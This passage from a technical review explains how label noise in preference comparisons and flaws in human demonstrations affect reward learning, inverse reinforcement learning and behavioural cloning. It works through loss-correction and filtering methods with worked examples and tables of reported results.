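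In practice, reversed labels lower accuracy much more than random ones. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) reports a test of reversals on an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers. Each of its 750 training examples showed which of two texts shared the view expressed in a third. On a hard test, the model's accuracy was 80% with correct examples, 64% with 30% of them reversed, 49% with half reversed (about the same as before training), and 35% with 70% reversed. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, making half the labels random lowered a reward model's accuracy only from 84% to 76%.

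"Flip" usually means reverse, and Sikchi and colleagues say their setting is similar to that of Brown and colleagues, who counted wrong pairs. But that reading is hard to reconcile with another result from Sikchi and colleagues. The learner failed to open the door without the ten runs, and a ranking in the wrong order should be no better than none. Either the noise was random replacement, or the runs helped in a way that didn't depend on their order, perhaps by showing the reward model useful states that the learner had not yet reached.

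On either reading, the learner could still rely on the expert, because no noise was added to the comparisons that ranked the expert highest. Sikchi and colleagues suggest that the ranking only shapes the reward and leaves the expert's behaviour optimal. When they gave T-REX 10, 20 or 50 preferences without added noise, and no expert to follow during training, it never solved the door task. The 60% figure therefore applies to a ranking combined with an expert, and is little evidence of what a learner could do with the noisy ranking alone.

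### Learning a safety limit

Even low noise can noticeably harm a learner that needs the sizes of scores as well as their order. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, trained models to estimate the safety cost of a run from simulated comparisons and from labels marking each run as safe or unsafe. They then trained a policy to maximize reward while keeping its average cost below a limit.

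Noise was added to the preference labels in two tasks. In Goal, a robot drives to a target among obstacles, and in Block, a car has to get past a blocked stretch of road. Each learner had 20,000 queries in total. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions, which measures how far one has to shift to match the other, so zero is a perfect match.

| Label noise | Goal, standard Bradley–Terry | Goal, Li and colleagues' method | Block, standard Bradley–Terry | Block, Li and colleagues' method |
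|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.7 | 16.8 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 53.4 | 24.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 60.1 | 36.8 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| 30% | 79.6 | 82.8 | 10.2 | 9.4 |

In Goal, 5% noise increased the standard learner's distance by a quarter. Li and colleagues' method raises the estimated cost of unsafe runs, because a few runs with very high costs can dominate the average. It had a large lead without noise, but its distance more than doubled at 10% noise, and the lead was gone at 30%. Noise did much less damage in Block, which Li and colleagues attribute to the clear boundaries of highway driving, such as lane lines.

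These distances describe the cost model, and the policy's safety could change by more or less. Even without noise, ranking accuracy predicted safety poorly. In a harder navigation task with a cost limit of 40, the standard learner ordered 82% of pairs correctly, but its policy's true cost was 51. Li and colleagues' method ordered 80% correctly, and its policy's true cost was 37.5, within the limit.

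### Language models

Researchers who train language models often test higher flip rates. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, uses 20% and 40%. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested rates from 0% to 50% on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons of chatbot answers. At 10% flips, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. The gap halved at 16% flips in a model with 86 million parameters, and at 33% in one with 2 billion. For narrow gaps, the theory in the previous section predicts halving at 25%.

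To test how this affected the answers people would receive, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model pick its favourite. Wu used a reward model trained on the unaltered labels as a stand-in for the true goal. The benefit of picking from more answers shrank as the noise increased and disappeared when 50% of the labels were flipped. But every reward model's own scores kept rising with the number of answers, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement. The model trained at 50% noise had also learned a crude rule, since its scores tended to follow the length of the answer.

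The unaltered labels contain errors too. When Wu asked 50 people to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, they agreed with its labels only 56% of the time. Random flips correct some of the existing errors, so the test may make the learner look more tolerant than it is. The model that stands in for the true goal learned from the same labels, so the test also can't reveal mistakes that this model shares with the others.

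Wu then reversed 30% of the labels, chosen by margin. Reversing the pairs with the widest margins changed the smaller model's choice on 23% of pairs, while reversing those with the narrowest margins changed it on 40%, almost as many as when 50% of labels were reversed at random. This seems to contradict the argument that mistakes on near ties do little harm. However, Wu reversed every selected pair, whereas a Bradley–Terry judge ranks at least half of near ties correctly on average. Reversing every close pair creates a bias that the reward model can learn. Wu also counted changed choices rather than lost reward, and switching between two nearly equal answers may lose almost no reward.

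In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of the labels, probably mostly on close pairs. As the training set grew from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the best true reward that a language model could reach by picking high-scored answers kept rising. The noisy labels were therefore still useful, but the upward trend alone doesn't show how much the noise reduced the reward.

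### Why the tolerances disagree

The studies differ in almost everything that affects tolerance.

| Study | Comparisons | Errors | Other guidance for the learner | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, Hopper | 36 pairs from 9 runs | Neighbours swapped | Penalty on motor effort | Small up to about 15% |
| Lee and colleagues | Collected during training | 10% flips, or Bradley–Terry | Practice before the first question | Often poor policies |
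| Sikchi and colleagues, Door | 10 ranked runs | "Flipped" snippets | An expert's states | Near-expert policy at 60% |
| Li and colleagues, Goal | 20,000 queries | Noisy preference labels | Known task reward, safe/unsafe labels | Worse cost model at 5% |
| Wu | Public human dataset | Random flips | Answers from a trained language model | Benefit gone at 50% |
| Aouad and colleagues | 300,000 separate pairs | Bradley–Terry | Answers from a trained language model | More data still helped at 33.6% |

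Overlap among pairs helps when there are few comparisons. In Hopper, each run appears in eight pairs, so seven other comparisons can outweigh a wrong one. In Aouad and colleagues' data, no answer appears in more than one pair, so their reward models can correct for a wrong label only by learning from similar answers in other pairs.

A large dataset can make up for this. If a third of the labels are flipped at random, they carry about as much information as one-ninth as many correct labels. Under the square-root rule that Aouad and colleagues propose, a cut to one-ninth lowers the achievable gain by about 9% for a dataset of 300,000 comparisons and about 19% for one of 600. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests why a flip rate that ruins a small experiment may do little harm in a large one.

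The same percentage can also describe very different errors. Swapped neighbours and Bradley–Terry noise mostly affect close pairs, while uniform flips are equally likely to affect any pair. Errors can follow a pattern that more data won't average out. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes a test of this kind, which flips labels according to length so that shorter answers seem better.

When a learner queries the judge during training, a wrong answer can affect which behaviour the learner tries next, and so which pairs the judge sees. Akrour and colleagues observed this vicious circle in 2013. Later answers can also correct the resulting errors, which is impossible with a fixed dataset. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger, because both learners that query during training and learners that use a fixed dataset have failed at 20% noise or less, and no study changed only how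 it collected the answers.

Finally, a learner may look robust because it depends little on the comparisons. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), the language model first learns to imitate the preferred answers, so it can answer questions before it learns from comparisons. The embedding model looked robust on an easier test with natural examples, where its accuracy fell only from 69% to 61% when 90% of the training examples were reversed. But it had scored 65% before any training, so correct examples had added less than four points.

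## Can a learner correct for noisy rankings?

A learner can be designed to account for mistakes in the rankings, as well as relying on correct answers to outweigh them. The robot learners of 2013, for instance, averaged over the possible sizes of the gap an expert might misjudge. Most newer methods either change the loss, the number that training minimizes, or set aside answers that look wrong. A few estimate how reliable each judge is. These corrections can work very well when the errors resemble the ones their designers assumed, but much less well otherwise.

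### Changing the loss

Let g be the reward model's score for the run the owner chose minus its score for the run she rejected. With β = 1, the usual Bradley–Terry loss for her answer is

ℓ(g) = ln(1 + e^(−g))

This is close to zero when the scores agree with her by a wide margin, and large when they strongly disagree.

Label smoothing trains on a blend of her answer and the opposite answer:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) · ℓ(g) + ε · ℓ(−g)

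If the expert judges a pair only once, the usual loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. The smoothed loss with ε = 0.1 is lowest at a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2 points, so one answer can't make the reward model very confident. But the flipped answers have already multiplied the signal by 1 − 2ε, and smoothing multiplies it by the same factor again.

Robust DPO, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the opposite answer where label smoothing adds it:

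debiased loss = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(g) − ε · ℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2ε)

A flip changes the sign of g. If an unflipped answer would have a loss of ℓ(g), the average debiased loss over flips is

{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(g) − εℓ(−g)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−g) − εℓ(g)]} / (1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] · ℓ(g) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(g)

The ℓ(−g) terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, so the learner's loss is, on average, the same as it would be without flips.

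A learner can also build the flips into its model of the judge, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. It then minimises −ln[ε + (1 − 2ε)p], where ε is the probability of a flip and p is the Bradley–Terry probability of the judge's answer. With unlimited answers, the average of this loss is lowest at the correct gap, even though it differs from the clean loss, as Chowdhury and colleagues object.

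The table shows all four losses for the 20-second and 50-second docks, which are 3 points apart. The owner's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and 10% of them are then reversed. Each step starts from correct scores, and a positive step moves the scores towards her answer.

| Loss (ε = 0.1) | Step after a right answer | Step after a wrong answer | Gap learned from unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
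| Usual | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.83 |
| Label smoothing | −0.05 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| Flips in the judge model | 0.04 | 0.26 | 3 |
| Debiased | 0.17 | 1.08 | 3 |

The debiased loss adds ε / (1 − 2ε), here 0.125, to every step, so a wrong answer does more damage than usual. The method relies on right answers outnumbering wrong ones. Because the added amount never shrinks, however wide the gap becomes, a large network given each pair only once can keep lowering its loss by memorising the expert's mistakes with ever more confidence.

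Because ℓ(g) and ℓ(−g) differ by exactly g, the variance that flips add to the debiased loss of one answer is

variance = ε(1 − ε) · g² / (1 − 2ε)²

| Flip rate ε | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at g = 1 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 1.3 | 6 | 25 | 625 |

Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the learner can skip the division by 1 − 2ε without changing which policy is best, and that the variance then stays bounded. But skipping the division also shrinks the signal by the same factor, so the signal is no easier to distinguish from the noise.

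The correction also requires an accurate value of ε. If the true rate is 10% but the correction uses 20%, the learned gap is 1.44 points for a pair whose true gap is 1 point. For the 3-point pair, the corrected win rate exceeds 100%, so the learned gap grows without limit.

When ε is known, the correction can work very well. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and reversed 40% of the 10,000 training labels. The average reward was 0.99 with correct labels. With noisy labels, it was 0.88 without a correction, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with the debiased loss. When they trained a separate reward model first, smoothing did help. The policy scored 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the debiased loss.

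The experiments in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* showed no such benefit. The researchers reversed 40% of the labels in two public datasets and gave robust DPO that rate. On HH-RLHF, with another language model as the judge, answers from the model trained with robust DPO beat reference answers 79.7% of the time, compared with 79.6% for ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 55.2% and 55.5%.

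Errors already in the data may be part of the reason. The classifier's labels had no errors before the flips, but Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. Flipping 40% of such labels gives a total error rate of about 45%, which leaves half the signal that a correction for 40% assumes.

### Losses that do not need the flip rate

A symmetric loss avoids this problem. Its values for an answer and the opposite answer always add up to the same constant K:

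ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) = K

With a share ε of the answers reversed, the average loss is then

(1 − ε)ℓ(g) + εℓ(−g) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(g) + εK

Flips scale down the average loss and add a constant, so the reward model with the lowest average loss on clean answers also has the lowest on flipped ones. This holds for any ε below one half, so the learner can train without an estimate of ε. It doesn't hold for the usual loss, where ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) grows with the size of the gap and flips therefore penalise wide gaps.

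One symmetric loss is the sigmoid loss, 1 / (1 + e^g), the probability that the reward model assigns to the answer the owner rejected. On the 3-point pair, a correct ranking and a wrong ranking each move the scores by 0.045 of a step in opposite directions, so the overall direction depends on which kind of ranking is more common.

This tolerance means the learner loses information about how strong the preferences are. With unlimited answers, the sigmoid loss keeps widening the gap between two runs' learned rewards whether the better run wins 55% or 95% of the time. The researchers prove that the resulting order is correct, and that training on a reward with the correct order produces a better policy than the starting one. But their proof concerns actions with fixed rewards. To choose between a reliable route and an uncertain short cut, the docking robot needs a measure of how much better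 one run is than another.

In a test with 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was better, flipping 30% of the preferences lowered accuracy from 90% to 66% with the usual loss and from 91% to 81% with the sigmoid loss. The gap between the losses was smaller for the language models. With 40% of preferences flipped, the sigmoid loss won 82.1% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, 2.5 and 5.2 points more than ordinary DPO. With no added flips, it already led by 1.3 and 3 points. The published version of this work, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes the method as competitive with or better than earlier robust methods when noise is high.

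Symmetric losses can also handle some errors that favour one side. Suppose the owner always picks the better run when it is on the left of the screen, but wrongly picks the left run in 30% of the other pairs. Swapping the two runs reverses both the answer and the sign of the score difference, so the loss doesn't change. The learner can therefore treat the data as if the sides had been shuffled at random. If the better run was on each side half the time, the error rate after shuffling is the average, 15%, for both sides.

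The reduction works here because the side of the screen a run appears on is unrelated to its quality. The researchers also describe an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model. Shuffling doesn't correct this bias, because the annotator is wrong whenever the older model's answer is better, whichever side it is on. The researchers' theory assumes that error rates are below one half and don't depend on the pair being compared, and they list the second assumption as a limitation.

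### Filtering out suspicious answers

*RIME*, the method Cheng and colleagues used in their backflip experiment, is designed to detect wrong answers. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so an answer that still has a high loss after some training is more likely to be wrong.

To decide how high is too high, suppose every correct answer has a loss of at most ρ. The reward model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the reversed answer. A reversed answer must therefore have a loss of at least

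−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

If ρ is 0.2, this cut-off is 1.7, which corresponds to a probability of 18%. RIME estimates ρ from the highest loss among the answers it trusted in the previous update. Correct answers about unfamiliar behaviour can also have high losses, so RIME then raises the cut-off by three standard deviations of the losses at first and by one later.

The learner treats answers below the cut-off as reliable and trains on them unchanged. If the reward model gives an answer a probability under 0.1%, the learner reverses the answer before training on it. It leaves out the rest. The learner sorts the answers again at every training step, so an answer left out at one step can be used later.

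A filter that relies on the reward model is least reliable at the start, when the reward model has had almost no training. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a warm start. PEBBLE, the learner they built on, first practises by earning a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. It then starts collecting preferences with an untrained reward model, and the policy can quickly forget what it practised. RIME trains the reward model to predict the bonus during practice, then keeps the reward model, the policy and the network that estimates future reward when it starts collecting preferences.

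The next table shows the results when a simulated judge reversed 30% of the answers. Cheng and colleagues added other corrections to PEBBLE. One used mean absolute error, which for comparisons equals the sigmoid loss up to a constant factor. Another dropped the answers with the highest losses, gradually increasing the share dropped up to 30%, which was also the share the judge reversed.

| Task | PEBBLE | With label smoothing | With sigmoid-type loss | With highest losses dropped | RIME |
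|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs (return) | 431 | 425 | 453 | 572 | 741 |
| Walking on four legs (return) | 125 | 117 | 246 | 295 | 301 |
| Pressing a button (success) | 22% | 28% | 71% | 74% | 80% |
| Hammering a nail (success) | 9% | 4% | 18% | 38% | 59% |

Label smoothing hardly helped, while both filters beat PEBBLE on every task in the table. On the two-legged task, RIME's warm start alone raised the return from 431 to 483 and its filter alone raised it to 457, but together they raised it to 741. In a running task that isn't in the table, RIME did no better than PEBBLE. Over five error rates, RIME's return averaged 602 and PEBBLE's averaged 605.

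These results also depended on extra answers. Cheng and colleagues gave both RIME and PEBBLE twice as many answers on most tasks once the flip rate reached 20%. With the original 500 answers, RIME's return on the two-legged task fell from 909 at 10% flips to 493 at 30%. Its success rate at pressing the button fell from nearly 100% to 39%.

### Which judges to believe

When several people answer the questions, a learner can look for patterns in each person's mistakes. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each judge k a trust value α, which acts as a rationality coefficient that can fall below zero:

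P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_k · (R(A) − R(B))))

The learner fits the trust values and the reward R together. After each answer, it changes the judge's trust in proportion to

(answer − predicted probability) · (R(A) − R(B))

where the answer is 1 for A and 0 for B. A judge who keeps agreeing with the current scores gains trust. Someone who answers at random drifts towards zero and loses influence. Someone who consistently picks the worse run ends up with negative trust, which turns each of their answers into evidence for the opposite. This is useful if a judge has mixed up the buttons, for example.

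Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the formula's probabilities unchanged, so both versions fit the data equally well. The learner starts with equal trust in everyone and equal scores for all runs, so the majority determines which version it adopts. The scores first move in the majority's direction, and the trust values then follow the scores.

In simulations with three reliable judges and one who was consistently wrong, the method found the correct direction in all 200 runs. When it started from large random scores, it did so in only 36% of runs. With one reliable judge and three who were consistently wrong, it never found the correct direction. With ten judges, it succeeded about 99% of the time across every mix in which reliable judges outnumbered consistently wrong ones.

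Hosseini and colleagues then trained policies with four simulated judges, one of them consistently wrong. In a task that involved sweeping an object into a hole, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as RIME, while PEBBLE's success rate stayed near zero. RIME was designed for random flips, so this comparison favours the new method. The new method's lead was smaller when the wrong judge was replaced with one that answered at random.

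A judge who is always wrong can be more useful than one who guesses. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable judges and three who guessed produced a return of 263. Replacing one of the guessers with a judge who was always wrong raised the return to 533.

But inverting someone's answers makes sense only if everyone has the same goal. Of the 100 robot owners in the earlier example, 60 preferred a fast dock and 40 a gentle one. On pairs that compare the two, the learner would give the 40 negative trust and count each of their preferences for a gentle dock as a preference for a fast one.

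A mixture-of-experts reward model allows for more than one standard of judgement. In the model that Yuan and colleagues tested on crowdsourced comparisons, the "experts" are four components of a neural network. Each one scores the whole trajectory, and a small network called a router weights each score based on the trajectory. The reward is the weighted average, and a penalty during training keeps the router from using only one component.

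The model had the best average in each of three groups of tasks, although not the best result on every task. But the router's input doesn't include who gave an answer, and the model still gives each trajectory a single score. If two people disagree about the same pair, the model can only fit a compromise between them, as a simpler model would.

### When errors follow the behaviour

Real mistakes tend to depend on what is in the clips. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME on such errors in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Depending on the test, the simulated judge erred on pairs of similar movements, pairs that differed greatly in motor effort, pairs the learner's own reward model scored almost equally, or pairs chosen by a combination of these criteria. The table compares average returns over five runs with 30% of the answers wrong.

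| Where the errors fall | Two-legged walking: RIME / PEBBLE | Running: RIME / PEBBLE | Four-legged walking: RIME / PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere (uniform flips) | 363 / 535 | 473 / 466 | 313 / 130 |
| Different motor effort | 625 / 209 | 440 / 307 | 216 / 127 |
| Similar movements | 517 / 361 | 381 / 399 | 214 / 136 |
| The model's near ties | 498 / 280 | 182 / 322 | 195 / 146 |
| Similar movements and near ties | 369 / 391 | 295 / 514 | 156 / 154 |

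The study's main result is that methods without a filter can beat RIME in most settings. At least one of three such methods did better than RIME in 94% of the settings for running, 63% for two-legged walking and 56% for four-legged walking. If all four methods were equally good, at least one of the other three would beat RIME 75% of the time, so RIME did worse than chance only in running. Taken alone, PEBBLE beat RIME in 30 of the 84 settings with behaviour-dependent errors, and 18 of those were in running.

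The averages are also uncertain, with standard deviations often above 100. Even with uniform flips, RIME's return on two-legged walking at 30% noise was 363, compared with 741 in its original paper for the same number of answers. Still, the running results show that a filter can hurt performance. When 40% of the answers were wrong, all on pairs the model scored as nearly equal, RIME's return fell to 2, while PEBBLE's reached 188.

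Near ties are difficult partly because of how the filter's cut-off works. If the reward model scores two runs equally, both answers have a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69, so no threshold can separate the right answer from the wrong one. Early in training, the reward model may also score an excellent run and a poor one almost equally because it hasn't yet learned the difference. A mistake on such a pair can hide a difference the learner still needs to learn.

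Errors that share a cause are even harder to correct. The owner who overlooks light scrapes misjudges 80 of every 100 pairs in which the faster run scrapes the wall, so the reward model learns to favor the faster run in those pairs. Her 20 correct answers then have the highest losses. If the filter removes them, the error rate on those pairs rises from 80% to 100%. Random flips are easier to find because they contradict the pattern in the other answers.

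Errors that depend on behaviour are sometimes less harmful than uniform flips. In two-legged walking, RIME performed much better with errors tied to motor effort than with uniform flips, possibly because those errors were easy to recognise. In another test, a small vision-language model judged which of two images showed a pole closer to upright. It was wrong 46% of the time, mostly on similar images, but the learner still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for the same share of uniform flips.

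Knowing which kinds of pairs are likely to be misranked also helps. Li, Kethireddy and Das told the learner that errors occurred between similar movements and how common they were, so it could leave out the most similar pairs. It then did better than plain RIME at every noise level. At 30% and 40% noise, discarding the more similar half of all pairs helped even when the learner didn't know the error rate. In practice, someone would first have to find out what kind of mistakes the judges make.

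### What the answers cannot show

If each run appears in only one pair and each pair has only one ranking, the learner can identify a possible mistake only by assuming that similar runs should have similar scores.

Testing the reward model on held-out answers is of limited help. If the model orders a share a of pairs correctly and every answer has the same chance ε of being flipped, the model agrees with a share ε + (1 − 2ε)a of the answers. Agreement of 74% could mean a perfect model with 26% of answers flipped, or a model that is right 80% of the time with 10% flipped. It does show that the flip rate is at most 26%. Agreement also ranks models correctly, since a better model agrees more often. This supports Chowdhury and colleagues' method for choosing an unknown ε, which is to try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data. But if the owner overlooks scrapes, the same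 method favours a model that also gives them no weight.

A judge who changes 21% of her answers when asked each question twice might be slipping at random on 12% of all questions or guessing on 42% of them. Telling which takes four answers to each question, because three answers would disagree on 31.5% of the questions in both cases. Four answers would split two against two on about 7% of the questions if she slips at random, and on about 16% if she guesses on some of them. This assumes that she doesn't remember her earlier answers.

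Overlapping judges can reveal who errs most. If judges i and j make independent mistakes at rates that don't depend on the pair, they agree with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2ε_i)(1 − 2ε_j)

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ann and Cal on 66%, and Ben and Cal on 62%. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For Ann, (1 − 2ε)² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so her error rate ε is 10%. The same calculation gives 20% for Ben and 30% for Cal. Error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% fit equally well, and again only the assumption that most judges are reliable rules them out.

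The theorem by Hosseini and colleagues also requires enough judges to share pairs that all the judges are linked. The data then determine the rewards and trust values, apart from their scale, their starting point and the shared sign. The theorem doesn't cover their policy experiments, where each judge had separate pairs and only the shared reward model connected one judge's answers with another's.

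Overlap can't expose a bias that every judge shares. If Ann, Ben and Cal all miss the same scrapes, they agree with one another and look more reliable than they are.

Calibration questions, whose correct answers someone already knows, can determine the sign and the shared bias. A few might be enough to show that a judge has the buttons reversed. Estimating the flip rate takes more questions, especially when the rate is high. If a judge gets 40 of 100 calibration questions wrong, her true error rate is probably between 30% and 50%. At 30%, the debiased loss would multiply the signal by 2.5, and the multiplier grows without limit as the rate approaches 50%. The questions also have to cover the mistakes that judges make. An owner who never notices scrapes could get a perfect score if no calibration run includes contact with a wall.

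## How do imperfect demonstrations harm inverse reinforcement learning?

The docking robot's owner can also teach the robot by driving it herself. Suppose the best policy docks in 20 seconds and earns 8 points, but she drives clumsily and averages 30 seconds and 7 points. Whether the robot also learns to take the extra ten seconds depends on the learning method.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as docks completed and seconds taken. Their learner looks for a policy whose average feature counts match the demonstrator's. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give the reason this works. Let μ be the list of average counts and w the list of weights, none larger than 1 in size. If the robot's counts differ from the owner's by at most η in total, then

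|w · μ(robot) − w · μ(owner)| ≤ η

This holds for every such w, so the robot can earn about as much as its owner even if the learner never finds her true weights. For the same reason, the guarantee holds whether she drives well or badly. If the robot matches her counts, it docks in 30 seconds and earns 7 points.

Some of her errors may cancel out. If she veers left as often as right, her average position in the corridor is correct, but the veering still adds time and distance to the run. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) cites a proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner can outperform the demonstrator if it is told which features are good and which are bad. A learner that is told extra time always makes a run worse can look for a policy that docks just as reliably in less time.

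### A slip as evidence about the reward

Other IRL methods model the demonstrator's mistakes, usually with the Boltzmann model, here applied to each action:

P(action a in state s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(β · Q(s, b)) over every action b)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there. The likelihood of a reward is the product of the probabilities of all the recorded actions under that reward, and the learner picks the reward with the highest likelihood.

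Suppose two routes lead to the dock. The short one goes round a tight corner where the robot always scrapes the wall, and the clean one takes 10 seconds longer, which costs 1 point. The learner knows the price of a second but not c, the cost of a scrape, which is truly 3 points. The owner takes the clean route seven times out of eight and once turns into the short one by mistake. The clean route is better by c − 1 points, so

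P(clean) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(c − 1)))

likelihood of c = P(clean)⁷ · (1 − P(clean))

The likelihood is highest when P(clean) is 7/8, which gives c = 1 + (ln 7)/β. Without the slip, the likelihood would have kept rising as c grew. The single slip therefore makes the learner infer a finite penalty for scrapes, and the size of that penalty depends on the β the learner assumes.

| Assumed β | Inferred cost of a scrape | Longest detour the robot takes to avoid one |
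|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9 points | 49 seconds |
| 1 | 2.9 points | 29 seconds |
| 5 | 1.4 points | 14 seconds |

The owner's behaviour fits β = 1, and the estimate in that row is close to the true value. A learner that assumes β = 5 treats her as a very careful driver. If a scrape really cost 3 points, such a driver would choose the short route only about once in 22,000 drives. The owner chooses it more often than that, so the learner concludes that she hardly minds scrapes. When a clean route takes 20 seconds longer, the robot scrapes the wall instead and loses 1 point. More drives would not correct the error, since the learner would still put the cost at 1.4 points after 8,000 drives, 7,000 of them clean.

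Bad demonstrators can even reverse the inferred reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, prove this for a single choice between two actions, where one demonstrator nearly always takes the better action and the others always take the worse one. The learner gives the bad demonstrators a lower β, but enough of them still outweigh the good one. For example, if the good demonstrator is right 90% of the time and has a β of 5, nine bad ones with a β of 0.5 are enough to reverse the reward. A small positive β still treats a demonstrator's action as weak evidence that the action is good, whereas the negative trust values of Hosseini and colleagues treat an expert's comparison as evidence against the option the expert preferred.

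### When the robot copies actions instead

Behavioural cloning has no reward to get wrong, but the robot's copying errors can build up. Let p be the chance that the copy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits, and let T be the number of steps in a run. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T² · p

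Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, credit this bound to earlier work by two of them and note that on some problems the extra cost actually grows with T². This happens because the robot has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps by taking the robot somewhere the demonstrations don't cover.

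*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the growth with a robot that never recovers from its first error. This error comes at step t with probability p(1 − p)^(t−1) and spoils that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The table compares this robot with one that recovers at once.

| Steps | Error per step | Steps spoiled, instant recovery | Steps spoiled, no recovery | Bound, T²p |
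|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37 | 100 |

At 1% error over 100 steps, the bound is uninformative because a run's total penalty can't exceed 100 anyway, but the lost robot still wastes more than a third of its run.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, lets the robot act while the demonstrator says what she would have done in each state it reaches. The robot then retrains on all the data so far. Suppose the robot errs at rate p in the states it visits, and one wrong action adds at most u to the cost of a run that the demonstrator then finishes. The extra cost over T steps is then at most uTp. With u = 3, 100 steps and 1% error, this bound is 3, compared with 100 without DAgger.

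Later work found that plain cloning often does better than the T² bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study cloning that maximises the log-probability of the demonstrated actions. With n demonstrations, and C for the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, the loss relative to the demonstrator is at most of the order

T · C / n, if she always acts the same way in the same state

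T · √(C / n), if her actions are partly random

when the total reward can be as large as T. To keep the loss fixed when runs become twice as long, the learner needs twice as many demonstrations from a consistent demonstrator but, in the worst case, four times as many from a random one. Letting the learner query the demonstrator doesn't improve this worst case. If every deviation costs only a limited amount, the number of demonstrations grows in proportion to T even for a random demonstrator.

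These results assume that the robot uses the same rule at every step and that one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly. People often violate the second assumption because they react late. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) analysed human demonstrations of 90 simulated robot-arm tasks. The demonstrator's view from ten steps earlier predicted the action better than the current view did. A policy that acts only on the current view therefore can't copy these people exactly, however many demonstrations it has. Policies that acted on a delayed view did as well as action chunking, the popular technique of predicting a block of actions and carrying it out without looking again.

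*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that the buildup of errors mattered a good deal with only 100 demonstrations. With more data, it mattered more whether the demonstrator's actions depended only on the current state.

The T² bound also treats each action as either right or wrong, which suits discrete actions, such as choosing a button, better than continuous ones, such as setting a wheel speed. Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that when a robot rounds continuous actions to a fixed set of values, the harm from rounding grows only polynomially with the length of the run. Their proof requires a stable system, in which small disturbances don't grow by themselves, and a policy that satisfies a smoothness condition.

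All these bounds are relative to the demonstrator's performance. If the owner loses 1 point by driving badly and the copy loses another 0.5 by imitating her imperfectly, the copy's total regret is 1.5, but the bounds cover only the 0.5.

### Which errors more data can cure

More demonstrations can correct for the owner's random slips, which average out over repeated visits to a state, just as random flips average out over repeated answers. Brown and colleagues note that a clone may slightly outperform a demonstrator whose mistakes are roughly uniform. But a clone that reproduces the full range of the owner's actions, as many modern ones do, will also reproduce her slips.

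Mistakes in a demonstration can also be useful, because the demonstrator then has to show how to recover. Brown and colleagues describe a method, DART, that deliberately disturbs the demonstrator to produce these recoveries. A robot that has seen the demonstrator steer back from a wall is more likely to recover when it drifts toward the wall itself.

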